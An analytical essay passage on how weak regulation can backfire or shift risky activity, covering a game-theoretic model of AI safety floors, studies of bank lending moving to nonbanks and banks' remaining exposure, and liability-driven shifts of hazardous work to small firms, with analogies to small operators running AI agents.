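A rule can also backfire without any work changing hands. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The game runs in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
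2. The two parties agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer brings the technology to safety level β₀.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level β₁, or walks away, in which case both get nothing.
5. The product earns revenue, and the parties split it.

The full model also covers performance, but the simplest version has safety alone. Revenue is r for each unit of final safety, and the developer receives a share δ of it. Each party's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, scaled by c₀ for the developer and c₁ for the specialist. Their profits, or utilities, are:

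**Developer: U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²**

**Specialist: U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²**

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and δ is fixed at one half. The specialist moves last, so we work out its choice first. Each extra unit of safety brings it 0.5 in revenue, and its marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops at 0.25, where the two are equal. The developer anticipates this, makes the same calculation and also invests 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each party earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

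Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 0.4 and requires nothing of the developer. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the product already exceeded the minimum. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist will still raise safety to 0.4 by itself, because it earns 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 by doing so and nothing by dropping out. The developer then collects 0.2 at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned without the rule, so it stops investing.

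With an equal split, this happens for any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5. If the floor is lower, the developer earns more by continuing to invest. If it is higher, it exceeds the unregulated level of safety, so complying makes the product safer. The table below gives the results for several rules, all with the equal split.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
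|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.4 for the developer | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Regulating the developer alone improves safety here, because the specialist still adds its usual 0.25, but the developer earns slightly less than before. A strict floor on the specialist alone improves safety more but takes all of the specialist's profit. With floors of 0.5 and 1, safety doubles and both parties earn more than without a rule. Each had been investing too little because it paid the full cost of its effort but received only half of the revenue. The rule binds both to invest more, whereas the specialist would gain by breaking a voluntary promise once the developer had invested.

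A weak floor on the specialist can backfire with other numbers too. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, every fixed split that gives both parties something has some weak floor on the specialist that reduces safety. They also solved about 50,000 games that included performance and found the same effect when the specialist's floor was just below the unregulated level of safety.

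However, the size of the drop depends on the fixed split, which the parties bargain over in the paper. In its worked example, they choose the split that maximises their joint profit. A floor of 0.49 on the specialist then raises the developer's share from 50% to about 88% and leaves the specialist with no profit, but safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. Under the same kind of bargaining, the floor of 0.4 would leave safety at 0.5, because the parties would give the developer a little under 40%, and at that share it would again earn more by investing.

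The model concerns a party's position in the supply chain, not its size, so the specialist could be a global bank and the developer a laboratory with thirty staff. In the earlier formula for total harm, x is zero because nobody leaves. The rule fails because the activity that stays becomes more dangerous, which makes c negative.

Small operators could still be harmed by the developer's response, although this goes beyond what the paper models. If a developer did less safety work because it relied on its regulated customers to do it, freelancers would get the same less safe model, and nobody would require them to improve it. How much the developer cut back would depend on how many of its sales went to unregulated customers and how much those customers would pay for safety. Among the laws that apply to deployers, California's rules on automated decisions come closest to regulating the specialist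 alone, while the EU AI Act and Colorado's new Act also put duties on parties further up the supply chain.

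## Did lending leave the banks when their rules tightened?

Some of it did. In the US markets for large corporate loans and home mortgages, banks that faced tighter rules cut back, and nonbanks took over some of the lending they gave up. It is harder to say how much of the nonbanks' growth the rules caused, or whether the lending became more dangerous after it moved.

### A register of who owns each loan

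Large companies often borrow through syndicated loans, which several lenders fund together. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) uses US regulators' confidential register of syndicated loans above $20 million. The register lists each loan's owners every year, so it shows when a bank sells its share and who holds the loan afterwards. For term loans, which are paid out in full at the start, the share funded by nonbanks rose from about 20% in 1993 to about 70% in 2014.

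That rise alone does not show that rules caused it. Irani and colleagues therefore compared banks that held shares in the same loan in the same year. These banks all had the same borrower, so any difference in how they reacted must come from the banks themselves. Banks with less capital were more likely to sell, especially when examiners had criticised the loan, because criticised loans require more capital. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower was about 0.5 percentage points more likely to sell a criticised loan and 0.1 points more likely to sell a sound one. These differences are small compared with the 37% of cases in which banks reduced their share of a loan.

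Nonbanks also held a larger share of loans whose banks were short of capital. The nonbank share averaged 23.1%, and it was 3.25 percentage points higher when the banks' average capital ratio was 2.1 points lower, a typical amount of variation.

### The surprise in the American rules

A bank with little capital may also be badly managed, and that could be the real reason it sells loans. To rule this out, Irani and colleagues needed a capital shortage unrelated to how a bank ran its corporate lending. They used the shortage caused by Basel III, the 2010 international agreement that raised capital requirements after the financial crisis.

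Banks knew the international terms well in advance, but in June 2012 US regulators proposed a version with some unexpected details. The harshest was a lower limit on mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a bank to a fee for collecting payments on home loans. These rights could previously count for up to 50% of a bank's common equity, and the proposal cut that to 10%.

Suppose two banks have equal capital ratios and hold shares in the same corporate loan, but one also has a large mortgage-servicing business. The proposed rule leaves that bank short of capital for a reason unrelated to the loan. If it then sells its share while the other bank keeps its own, the proposed rule is the most likely explanation.

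Irani and colleagues found that, in the quarter after the announcement, each extra percentage point of required capital raised a bank's chance of selling a loan share by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average quarterly chance of 2.5%. The effect disappeared when they reran the analysis as if the announcement had come a quarter earlier.

The nonbanks' gain is less certain. Irani and colleagues write that the same extra point raised the nonbank share of a loan by 9.5 percentage points, but their estimated coefficient is 0.095, which means about 0.1 points if it is in the same units as their other results. The smaller figure seems right, because an extra 0.4% of banks' loan shares changing hands could hardly have moved a tenth of each loan to nonbanks.

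The evidence that the rule moved loans is good, but the measured effect is small. The measurement covers only sales of existing loans in one quarter and leaves out new loans that banks chose not to make. Irani and colleagues cite a broader estimate by Berrospide and Edge, who found that a one-point increase in requirements cut the growth of a bank's business lending by 1.4 percentage points.

Nonbanks took over some kinds of loan and not others. The table shows who bought the shares in about 13,000 sales by US banks between 2002 and 2014 that Irani and colleagues could match to a single buyer. A credit line lets a company borrow up to a limit whenever it needs to, so the lender must always be able to provide the cash. A collateralised loan obligation (CLO) is a vehicle that buys many corporate loans and sells investors claims on the pool.

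| Buyer | Term loans | Credit lines |
|---|---|---|
| Other banks | 32.6% | 92.1% |
| CLOs | 37.4% | 1.7% |
| Mutual funds | 11.0% | 0.4% |
| Insurers and pension funds | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Hedge funds and private equity | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Finance companies and broker-dealers | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Others | 8.8% | 2.8% |

### What happened to the loans in 2008

Irani and colleagues also followed 6,439 loans that were outstanding at the end of 2006 through the financial crisis. Because these loans predate Basel III, they are evidence of how nonbank funding behaved under stress but not of how Basel III affected it.

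The loss of credit depended heavily on which nonbanks had provided the money. Investors in hedge funds and similar vehicles can often withdraw at short notice, and broker-dealers can lose their funding just as fast. For every ten percentage points of a loan that came from these fragile lenders, the loan was about four percentage points more likely to have left the register by the end of 2008, compared with an average of 66%. Lending by insurers and pension funds, whose obligations are long and predictable, had no such association with lost credit. During 2008 they bought loan shares worth 13.2% of their earlier holdings and sold 6.5%.

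Prices followed the same pattern. Among 116 loans with published quotes, the average price fell by 8.8 percentage points between 2007 and 2008, and prices fell further for loans in which fragile nonbanks held a larger share.

But the fragile group funded only 2% of the average loan in the full sample, which by the same estimate accounts for less than one percentage point of the 66%. Irani and colleagues could not classify CLOs, the largest nonbank investors, as either stable or fragile. They also could not compare lenders within a single loan in this analysis, so nonbanks may have held riskier loans to begin with, although they found no sign of this in the borrowers' later performance.

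In the earlier formula for total harm, k is how many times as much harm an activity does after it moves. The 2008 evidence suggests that k varies among nonbanks. It may have been well above 1 for a loan that went to a hedge fund, and close to 1 or even lower for one that went to a pension fund.

### Guidance that moved risky loans

Banks can also cut back lending without a new capital requirement. In March 2013 the three federal bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which go to companies with low credit ratings or heavy debts. The regulators wanted to curb risky lending by banks and improve how banks assessed borrowers.

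Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators clarified it in November 2014. Those banks then cut their leveraged lending, and some of it moved to nonbanks. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, but nonbanks did borrow more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund these loans, so the banks may still have been exposed to some of the risk.

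### Did the new lenders take less care?

*Non-bank lending and firm performance* (Biswas, Ozkan and Yin, 2025) is less reassuring. It covers 12,900 leveraged loans to US companies between 1997 and 2016. In 1,232 of them, at least one lead arranger (a lender that negotiates the loan and organises the other lenders) was a nonbank.

Companies that borrow from nonbanks tend to be riskier and less profitable from the start, so Biswas and colleagues reweighted the banks' borrowers until the two groups matched on average in size, debt, profitability and several other measures. Over the three years after the loan, the nonbanks' borrowers still had annual earnings that were lower by 1.1% of assets, compared with an average of 10.6% of assets. Their share-price swings that the wider market did not explain were also about 5% larger.

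Biswas and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker monitoring, which they did not observe directly but inferred partly from the contracts. Nonbank loans ran for longer and were seven percentage points less likely to include financial covenants. These are promises, such as keeping debt below a set level, that give a lender regular figures to check. A comparison among the nonbanks' own borrowers is more persuasive. Companies that dealt only with nonbank arrangers in a given year later earned less than similar bank borrowers, by 1.9% of assets, while those that also used a bank arranger did about as well as the bank borrowers.

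This need not contradict Kim and colleagues. A lender can be just as strict in choosing borrowers and then check on them less often. Nonbanks also protected themselves by asking for collateral more often and charging about 0.8 percentage points more interest. The gap in performance may not exist for every kind of borrower. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that Chernenko, Erel and Prilmeier found none among mid-sized companies.

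Biswas and colleagues used the November 2014 clarification as a natural experiment to get closer to cause and effect. They expected it to have more force in states with strict bank regulators. Borrowers in those states became 5.6 percentage points more likely than others to use a nonbank arranger. These borrowers' quarterly earnings also fell by an extra 0.3% of assets, about a tenth of the average.

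The switch to nonbanks can't explain the whole fall in earnings. If the extra 5.6% of borrowers who switched had borne all of it, they would each have lost earnings worth more than 5% of their assets every quarter, when the average company earned only 3%. Other borrowers must have lost earnings too. Some of them probably got less credit, because Biswas and colleagues also found that banks in the strict states made fewer leveraged loans. Oil prices collapsed at about the same time, which could have affected the result if those states had more energy companies. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the guidance hurt some borrowers, but it is weak evidence that poor monitoring by nonbanks was the reason.

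### Regulation and technology in the mortgage market

Nonbanks' share of new US home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and online lenders grew especially fast. Rules and technology were both changing then. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effects of the two in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*.

Buchak and colleagues first compared places where banks had come under more or less pressure from four sources: capital requirements, the treatment of mortgage servicing rights, lawsuits over mortgages, and the transfer of some lenders to a new supervisor when the Office of Thrift Supervision closed. Traditional banks shrank more where these burdens were heavier, and nonbanks replaced only part of the lost lending. This means that m in the formula, the share of departing activity that reappears elsewhere, was below 1.

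Buchak and colleagues then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate what drove the nonbanks' growth. They attributed roughly 60% to regulation and 30% to technology. Their 2017 draft had put the split at about 55% and 35%, so the exact figures depend on modelling choices. The regulation share also includes the effect of the lawsuits.

Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, so their customers were paying extra for a more convenient service. A lender whose only advantage was lighter regulation would have had to attract customers with a lower price.

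Nonbanks could not replace banks everywhere in this market either. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, found that nonbanks took over mortgages that are easy to sell on, but made less headway with those a lender has to keep and fund itself. Banks have probably kept their hold on corporate credit lines for a similar reason.

### Loosen the banks' rules or extend them?

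US bank regulators withdrew the leveraged-lending guidance in December 2025. The withdrawal may eventually help test the guidance's effect, because loans it pushed out of banks could now return. But nonbanks have had more than a decade to hire staff and get to know these borrowers, so if the loans stay where they are, that will not prove the guidance had no effect.

Bowman blames excessive post-crisis requirements for the banks' loss of corporate lending since 2015. In May 2026 she pointed out that capital rules favour a bank's loan to a private credit fund, which lends investors' money to companies, over a loan directly to a creditworthy company. A bank can therefore do better by lending to the fund than by competing with it for corporate loans. A March 2026 proposal would narrow the difference by counting loans to companies that the bank judges to be investment grade at 65% of their value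 instead of 100%.

Such a change has a fairly small effect on the price of a loan. Suppose a bank needs capital equal to 10% of its weighted assets, and that capital costs it eight percentage points a year more than debt. On a $100 loan, the proposal would free $3.50 of capital and save the bank 28 cents a year, or 0.28 percentage points. That could matter to a sound company choosing between a bank and a fund, but it matters much less to the riskier companies that many private lenders serve. Bowman reports that business development companies, one type of private lender, make most of their loans at four or more percentage points above the benchmark rate, while large banks make most of theirs at two points or less above it.

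Bowman cites Irani and colleagues, but their study supports a weaker claim than hers. Their data end in 2014, just before the decade she describes. The nonbank share of term loans also grew fastest between 2002 and 2006, before Basel III or the guidance existed. Post-crisis rules therefore could not have contributed to that growth, though older capital rules may have.

Others agree that lending moved but draw the opposite conclusion, that regulation should extend to the nonbanks that took it up. Biswas and colleagues criticise policies that constrain banks without constraining nonbanks at the same time. Barr calls for stricter rules on nonbanks. Seru (2019), who co-wrote the mortgage research, takes no position here on whether to extend regulation, but argues that regulators should analyse a policy's effects on banks and nonbanks together.

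The case for extending regulation to nonbank lenders is that lowering banks' capital requirements to win loans back would also lower them for every similar loan that was never going to leave. If 5% of loans would return, the bank would hold less capital against the other 95% as well. The main difficulty with extending regulation is deciding which lenders to include. The 2008 evidence gives a reason to restrain lenders that can lose their funding overnight, but much less reason to burden a pension fund that was buying while others sold.

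### How far the comparison reaches agents

The leveraged-lending episode is the most relevant one for agents because the pressure came from supervisors, not a new law. Large American banks that run agents are in a similar position today, since examiners can question them but there is no specific standard for them to meet. The episode suggests that a difference in supervision alone can move work between firms, and that banks may change little until examiners spell out what they want.

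Nonbanks' trouble with credit lines has a likely counterpart too, in the agent work that a freelancer cannot take over without a bank's credentials.

The 60% figure for mortgages should not be applied to AI agents. Online mortgage lending developed over years, while OpenClaw much more suddenly made agents available to people who cannot program. Technology therefore probably explains a much larger share of small operators' growth than it did of nonbank lenders' growth.

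The businesses that took over the loans were also very different from MJ Rathbun's operator. The average loan in the register was about $275 million, and most of the nonbank buyers were investment vehicles with professional managers. Their closest equivalent among agent users is a mid-sized software company. Irani and colleagues cite a German case that is closer to small operators, in which de Roure, Pelizzon and Thakor found that stricter capital requirements shifted some consumer credit from banks to peer-to-peer lending. Individuals can fund these loans, but a platform still arranges each one and keeps the accounts. If professional lenders monitor borrowers less than banks do, a hobbyist may well monitor an agent far less than a bank would, but the lending studies give no way to estimate how much less.

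A term loan also keeps the same borrower, interest rate and repayment date when it changes hands. An agent task may change, because a freelancer who takes it over from a bank may use a different model, give the model wider permissions and skip the review. The move can therefore make the task more or less dangerous.

The lack of records on agent tasks is the difference from bank lending that researchers will find hardest to overcome. Irani and colleagues could isolate the effect of a rule because regulators list the owners of every large syndicated loan. No such list seems to exist for agent tasks. If a bank stops using an agent to review contracts and a freelancer's agent does the job instead, the only trace may be an invoice that doesn't mention an agent. Even in finance, records are incomplete. Bowman complains that a single industry code covers hedge funds, private equity funds and private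 credit funds, and the Federal Reserve plans to make the largest banks report more about the nonbanks they lend to.

A comparable study of agents would need similar firms, some covered by a new rule and some not, and a record of who did the work before and after it took effect. California's rules on automated decisions have a revenue threshold, so they could create those two groups from January 2027. The record would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from freelance marketplaces or developers' usage logs.

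## Where did the exposure end up after lending moved?

Part of the exposure stayed with the banks. A nonbank (NBFI) that takes over a corporate loan has to fund it, and often borrows some of the money from a bank. For this reason, Acharya, Cetorelli and Tuckman argue in *Where Do Banks End and NBFIs Begin?* (2024) that the risk changed form, with banks now lending to the nonbanks that lend to risky borrowers. They reject the usual view that the risk migrated from banks to nonbanks. In *Transformed Intermediation* (2026), they describe nonbanks as taking more of the credit risk (the risk that a borrower won't repay) and banks as taking more of the liquidity risk (the risk of having to find cash at short notice).

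### One loan, before and after

Suppose a bank lends a company $100. Later, a private credit fund makes the same loan instead, using $50 from its investors and $50 borrowed from the bank. The bank's loan to the fund is senior, so the fund must repay it in full before the investors get anything back. The bank also gives the fund a $10 credit line, a binding promise to lend that much more on request. The amounts are illustrative.

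| | What it holds | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, before | $100 loan to the company | $90 deposits and other debt, $10 shareholders |
| Fund, after | $100 loan to the company | $50 senior loan from the bank, $50 investors |
| Bank, after | $50 senior loan to the fund | $45 deposits and other debt, $5 shareholders |
| Bank's credit line, after | Promise to lend the fund another $10 | Nothing until the fund asks for the cash |

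If the company repays only $70, the bank would lose $30 as a direct lender. With the fund in between, the investors lose the $30, and the bank loses money only if the company repays less than $50.

Suppose that investors want $10 back during a crisis. The fund cannot quickly sell part of the loan, so it draws on the credit line to pay them. The bank has to find $10 in cash, probably while other funds are drawing on their lines too. The bank's loan to the fund is also less safe, because the fund now owes it $60 and only $40 of investors' money remains to absorb losses.

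| Company repays | Bank's loss as direct lender | Bank's loss through the fund | Bank's loss if the fund has drawn the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $70 | $30 | $0 | $0 |
| $55 | $45 | $0 | $5 |
| $40 | $60 | $10 | $20 |

With the credit line, a demand for cash can therefore cause the bank a loss that investors who left early avoid. The bank still loses far less in every bad case than it would have as a direct lender.

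The comparison changes somewhat if the bank uses its spare $50 to fund a second loan on the same terms. Its $100 then supports $200 of corporate lending, and it has promised $20 in emergency cash. Each dollar it lends is safer, but the bank now depends on twice as much lending that other firms control.

### How much banks have promised

US banks' credit commitments to nonbanks reached $2.6 trillion at the end of 2025, 14% more than a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*. This is more than banks have actually lent, because commitments include credit lines that nonbanks have not yet drawn (Callahan, *Bank Lending, NBFIs, and the Changing Architecture of Credit*, 2025). About a quarter of the total, or roughly $650 billion, was for private equity, private credit and business development companies, and commitments to that group grew by 17%. Loans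 to nonbanks have been banks' fastest-growing type of lending since the 2008–2009 crisis, according to the FDIC's *Bank Lending to Nondepository Financial Institutions* (2026).

Credit lines made up about 85% of the growth in bank credit to nonbanks between 2013 and 2023, which fits the claim that banks have taken on liquidity risk in particular. According to figures from Acharya and colleagues, repeated in *Reassessing Systemic Risk in Nonbank Financial Institutions* by the investment fund trade body AIMA, credit lines rose from $500 billion to around $1.5 trillion over that period, while term loans rose from about $125 billion to just over $300 billion.

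Nonbanks are much larger than these links. The Financial Stability Board's global total of $256.8 trillion includes pension funds and insurers, many of which borrow little from banks. Federal Reserve data for early 2023, which Acharya and colleagues used and AIMA reprints, show how much nonbanks' dependence on banks varies in the United States. Banks held 25% of broker-dealers' liabilities ($1.37 trillion of $5.43 trillion), 25% of real estate investment trusts', 15% of finance companies', 4% of life insurers' and none of pension funds'.

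Private credit is a small but fast-growing part of the nonbank sector. Between 2012 and the end of 2025, the assets of US private credit vehicles grew roughly eightfold, from about $240 billion to $1.9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026). US banks and credit unions held $29.2 trillion.

The March 2026 capital proposal would favour banks' direct loans to sound companies. It would also lower the minimum risk weights on certain securitisations, which are pools of loans that investors buy claims on. Experts interviewed for *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026) think this change could make financing private credit more attractive to banks.

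### Do nonbanks' troubles reach the banks?

In the 2024 paper, Acharya and colleagues found a correlation between banks' and nonbanks' abnormal share returns, the part of price movements that the wider market does not explain. Market-based measures of the two groups' systemic risk were also linked. This is consistent with trouble spreading between them, but banks and nonbanks may also fall together because they own similar assets.

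The 2026 test by Acharya and colleagues is more informative because it examines a specific link, the credit lines that banks give to nonbanks. They found that shocks to nonbanks spread to the banks that had given them credit lines, particularly in times of stress. Similar assets could still explain some of this, if banks tend to give lines to nonbanks whose business they know from their own lending. But a credit line is a direct way for the shock to reach the bank, and the stronger effect in times of stress fits, since nonbanks need their lines most when other funding is scarce.

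In a blog post that AIMA quotes, Acharya and colleagues cite the 2007–08 crisis and the start of the pandemic as precedents for such a rush for cash. They write that nonbanks' demands for cash "queue up at banks and then at the official sector". Banks can meet these demands because they have deposits and access to central bank lending, so the public safety net ends up supporting firms outside bank regulation.

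More recent events have tested the links only mildly. In her May 2026 speech, Bowman reported that recent bankruptcies had imposed losses on both banks and nonbanks. She did not name the companies or break the losses down, so her account does not show how much of the banks' losses came through loans to nonbanks and how much through their own loans to the companies.

Some private credit funds, mostly BDCs that give investors limited rights to take money out, have also faced a wave of withdrawals. According to Bowman, banks kept lending to BDCs and other private credit vehicles, and both commitments and amounts owed grew significantly over the year. 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's latest stability report, reports that by November BDCs were still limiting withdrawals and more money was leaving than arriving. It also reports that the banking system remained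 sound.

### The funds' reply

The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a trade body, rejects the idea that private credit funds depend on banks. It was responding to the 2024 paper, before the 2026 evidence on credit lines came out.

AIMA mainly argues that lending to a fund is safer for a bank than lending to companies. In its example, a bank lends 100 million directly to 20 companies. Half of them default, the bank recovers half of what those companies owe, and it loses 25 million. If the bank lends the 100 million to a fund instead, the fund adds 100 million from investors and lends the 200 million to 40 companies. The same default and recovery rates cost the fund 50 million, but the investors bear the whole loss.

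The total loss doubles, from 25 million to 50 million, because the fund lends twice as much, but AIMA describes it as the same in both cases. This mistake obscures the extra lending that the bank's money now supports, though AIMA is right that the bank is better protected. With half of each defaulted loan recovered, the bank would be repaid in full even if all 40 companies defaulted.

A fund with more debt gives the bank less protection, but still a lot. The law limits BDCs to two dollars of debt for every dollar of investors' money. At that limit, investors provide a third of the fund's assets, so a bank with a senior claim would lose money only if more than two-thirds of the fund's loans defaulted, again assuming the fund recovers half the value of each defaulted loan. Bowman agrees that losses would have to be abnormally high to endanger banks, and describes bank loans to these funds as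 generally well collateralised.

AIMA also argues that private credit funds are less prone to runs than banks. Depositors can withdraw at any time, while most private credit investors commit their money for five to seven years. Funds that allow withdrawals can require at least 90 days' notice, cap how much investors withdraw at once, or pay investors back only as the loans mature. In the earlier example, a fund that refused the $10 withdrawal would not have needed the bank's cash to pay it. The limits on BDC withdrawals in 2026 are an example of this protection.

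The protection does not remove every need for cash. Acharya and colleagues note that nonbanks also use bank credit to manage their day-to-day cash and to fund loans until they can package and sell them, which is called warehouse financing. AIMA adds that private loans rarely trade, so funds are unlikely to cause a crash by selling them in a rush. But a fund that cannot sell its loans has fewer ways to raise cash without its bank.

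In AIMA's own surveys, between a third and a half of direct lending funds did not borrow at all. For those funds, much of the risk probably did leave the banks, so Acharya and colleagues' argument applies less well. AIMA also fairly complains that their paper groups twelve very different kinds of nonbank. The 2008 evidence on syndicated loans also showed large differences between hedge funds and pension funds.

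AIMA's historical argument, that private credit kept lending in 2007–08 and during the pandemic while banks pulled back, is weaker. US private credit vehicles had only about an eighth of their present assets in 2012, so their record in 2008 is a poor guide to what would happen if today's much larger funds needed cash at the same time.

### What the figures can settle

The two sides emphasise different risks, so they disagree less than they seem to. The loan example supports AIMA on credit losses, because a bank with a senior claim is much safer than one that lends directly to the company. The growth in credit lines and the 2026 test support Acharya and colleagues on liquidity, since banks have promised nonbanks far more cash than before and are affected when those nonbanks get into trouble.

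The available data cannot show how large the banks' losses would be in a severe downturn. The Federal Reserve data on who funds whom have no separate category for private credit funds, and they count only money already borrowed, not undrawn credit lines. AIMA writes that only three of the twelve kinds of nonbank get more than 10% of their funding from banks, but it leaves out broker-dealers, many of which belong to banking groups. Neither source shows how much a typical private credit fund relies on its bank.

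Even the basic totals have been unreliable. The Federal Reserve recently reclassified borrowers using new data and raised its figure for commitments to private equity, BDCs and private credit by $261 billion, about two-fifths of the revised total for the group. Those commitments were already in the data under other headings. The Financial Stability Board also found severe limitations in regulators' data on private credit. In October 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook saw no additional risk to the financial system from private credit but wanted more information about the market (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*).

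A better test would track each fund's debts, undrawn credit lines and current loan values through a period of heavy withdrawals. If funds met the withdrawals from their own cash and banks' claims stayed well covered, that would support AIMA's view. If many funds drew on their credit lines at the same time and the cushion of investors' money shrank, that would support Acharya and colleagues on the danger as well as the links.

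AIMA would leave supervision where it is, arguing that regulators can manage the risk through the banks, whose stress tests already include losses on loans to nonbanks. That could work for risks that return to a bank through its own contracts, provided the bank and its examiner know enough about the borrower.

### Exposure without the activity

The lesson from banking is that regulated firms can stay exposed to an activity they no longer conduct. The same could happen with agents if a large firm stops running an agent for some task and pays a small operator whose agent does it instead. The large firm would remain exposed through the operator's access to its data and systems rather than through a loan. If a freelancer's agent leaks a bank's customer records, the bank still has to answer to its customers and its examiner.

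Such a firm might keep more of the risk than a bank that lends to a fund. The fund's investors put up $50 to absorb losses before the bank lost anything, whereas a judgment-proof freelancer has almost nothing to put up. But if a customer leaves the bank and hires the freelancer directly, the bank no longer bears any of that risk. Large firms' remaining exposure would therefore depend on how much of the work moves through contracts with them and what access those contracts give.

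## Did hazardous work outside finance move to small firms?

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold it the finished pesticide. Kepone dust soon covered the plant's floor, and emissions sometimes stopped traffic in the neighbourhood. In 1975 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided the plant had to be demolished. It also fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, which the company never paid because it was worth only $32.

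Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, cite this as a well-known example of a large firm delegating dangerous work, but one case cannot show how common the practice is. Studies of whole industries have mixed results. Small firms multiplied in industries with slow-acting hazards, while oil companies took work back from independent carriers when liability rose. For toxic spills and buried waste, the evidence that firms changed how much care they took is stronger than the evidence that work moved to other firms.

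### Diseases that appear decades later

The best-known evidence that liability drives hazardous work to small firms comes from *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990). The paper studies hazards that cause disease long after exposure. A firm that exposes its staff to a carcinogen in 1970 may not face claims until the 1990s, and by then a small company may have closed. A large firm can therefore protect its assets by leaving the dangerous step to a separate small company.

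Liability rules for hazardous work changed in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins used regressions to study the entry of small firms into US industries between 1967 and 1980. They ranked industries by what Alberini and Austin describe as potential liability for the long-term health of workers exposed to carcinogens, and found that small firms were drawn to the industries where that liability was highest. They concluded that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by roughly 20%, a figure Brooks quotes. That is a large increase from a motive that matters mainly in hazardous industries. If those industries had held half of all small corporations, this motive alone would have had to increase the number there by 40%.

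The entry of small firms does not prove that companies were evading liability, however. Federal rules on workplace safety and pollution also expanded in the 1970s and affected many of the same industries. If inspectors concentrated on large plants, small ones gained an advantage unrelated to lawsuits. Higher liability can also produce more small firms even when every firm can pay damages. If expected damages rise faster than output as a firm grows, the most profitable firm size falls, and more firms share the same market. A count of new firms also does not show whether large firms used to do their work, or whether more workers fell ill.

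Two other studies that Brooks cites come closer to the mechanism. Barney and colleagues found that firms facing more liability for employees' exposure to hazardous materials were more likely to outsource stages of production. Rebitzer found that petrochemical companies commonly left the safety training and supervision of some workers to contractors, although the petrochemical companies were often better placed to do it.

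### Toxic spills under stricter state laws

People usually notice a chemical spill at once, so the company responsible has less chance to disappear before it has to pay. Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, used spills to test state cleanup laws. The federal Superfund law makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst toxic sites. Many states passed similar laws for other sites, some with strict liability and some with a negligence rule. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, and they compared the spills that the EPA recorded in each state over those years.

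The strict laws looked harmful at first, because states that had them generally reported 30% to 70% more spills than their level of industry would predict. The spills also seemed to come from different plants under the two kinds of law. Under strict liability, states with more small plants (fewer than 20 employees) had more spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine, but states with more large plants did not. Under negligence rules, acid spills rose with the number of large plants. The ammonia result is weaker than Alberini and Austin suggest, because the difference between the two kinds of law is not statistically significant. For industrial solvents, the liability rule made little difference once they allowed for each state's mix of industries.

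In their 1999 paper, Alberini and Austin counted injuries from spills and also studied why states had adopted strict liability. States with strict liability again looked worse in a simple comparison, with more than twice as many injuries, but states with many past spills and injuries were more likely to adopt such a law. Alberini and Austin therefore estimated each state's chance of adopting strict liability from its spill record, industries, politics and other traits, and used that estimate in place of the law itself. Strict liability was then associated with about half as many injuries.

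That reversal depends on the method. Adjusting only for fixed differences between states still leaves injuries about 40% higher under strict liability. The method is also valid only if past spills affect later injuries solely through the law. This is doubtful, although any other effect would probably hide a reduction in injuries rather than create a false one. Injuries in the states with strict liability fell by about 10% over five years, but that figure doesn't account for a nationwide decline.

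This paper also found that in states with strict liability, having 1% more small plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of large plants was not associated with injuries. In negligence states, having 1% more large plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries.

In the 2002 version of their paper, Alberini and Austin conclude that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases. They also suggest that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes where liability was strict, though not necessarily grown in number. This fits the 1998 figures, which show that small plants rose only from 67% to 70% of all manufacturing plants between 1987 and 1995, and that their share was about the same in both groups of states.

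These findings can all be true. Suppose large plants cause 60 spills a year and small plants cause 40. Strict liability makes the large plants more careful and halves their spills to 30, but the small plants have little to lose and don't change. The total falls from 100 to 70, and the small plants' share rises from 40% to 57%, although no work has moved. Now suppose the large firms also pass some risky work to existing small firms, whose spills rise to 50. The total is then 80, still below the original 100, and the number of small firms hasn't grown.

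State totals cannot show which of these happened. They also count plants rather than companies, and a plant with fifteen workers may belong to a corporation that could pay for any spill.

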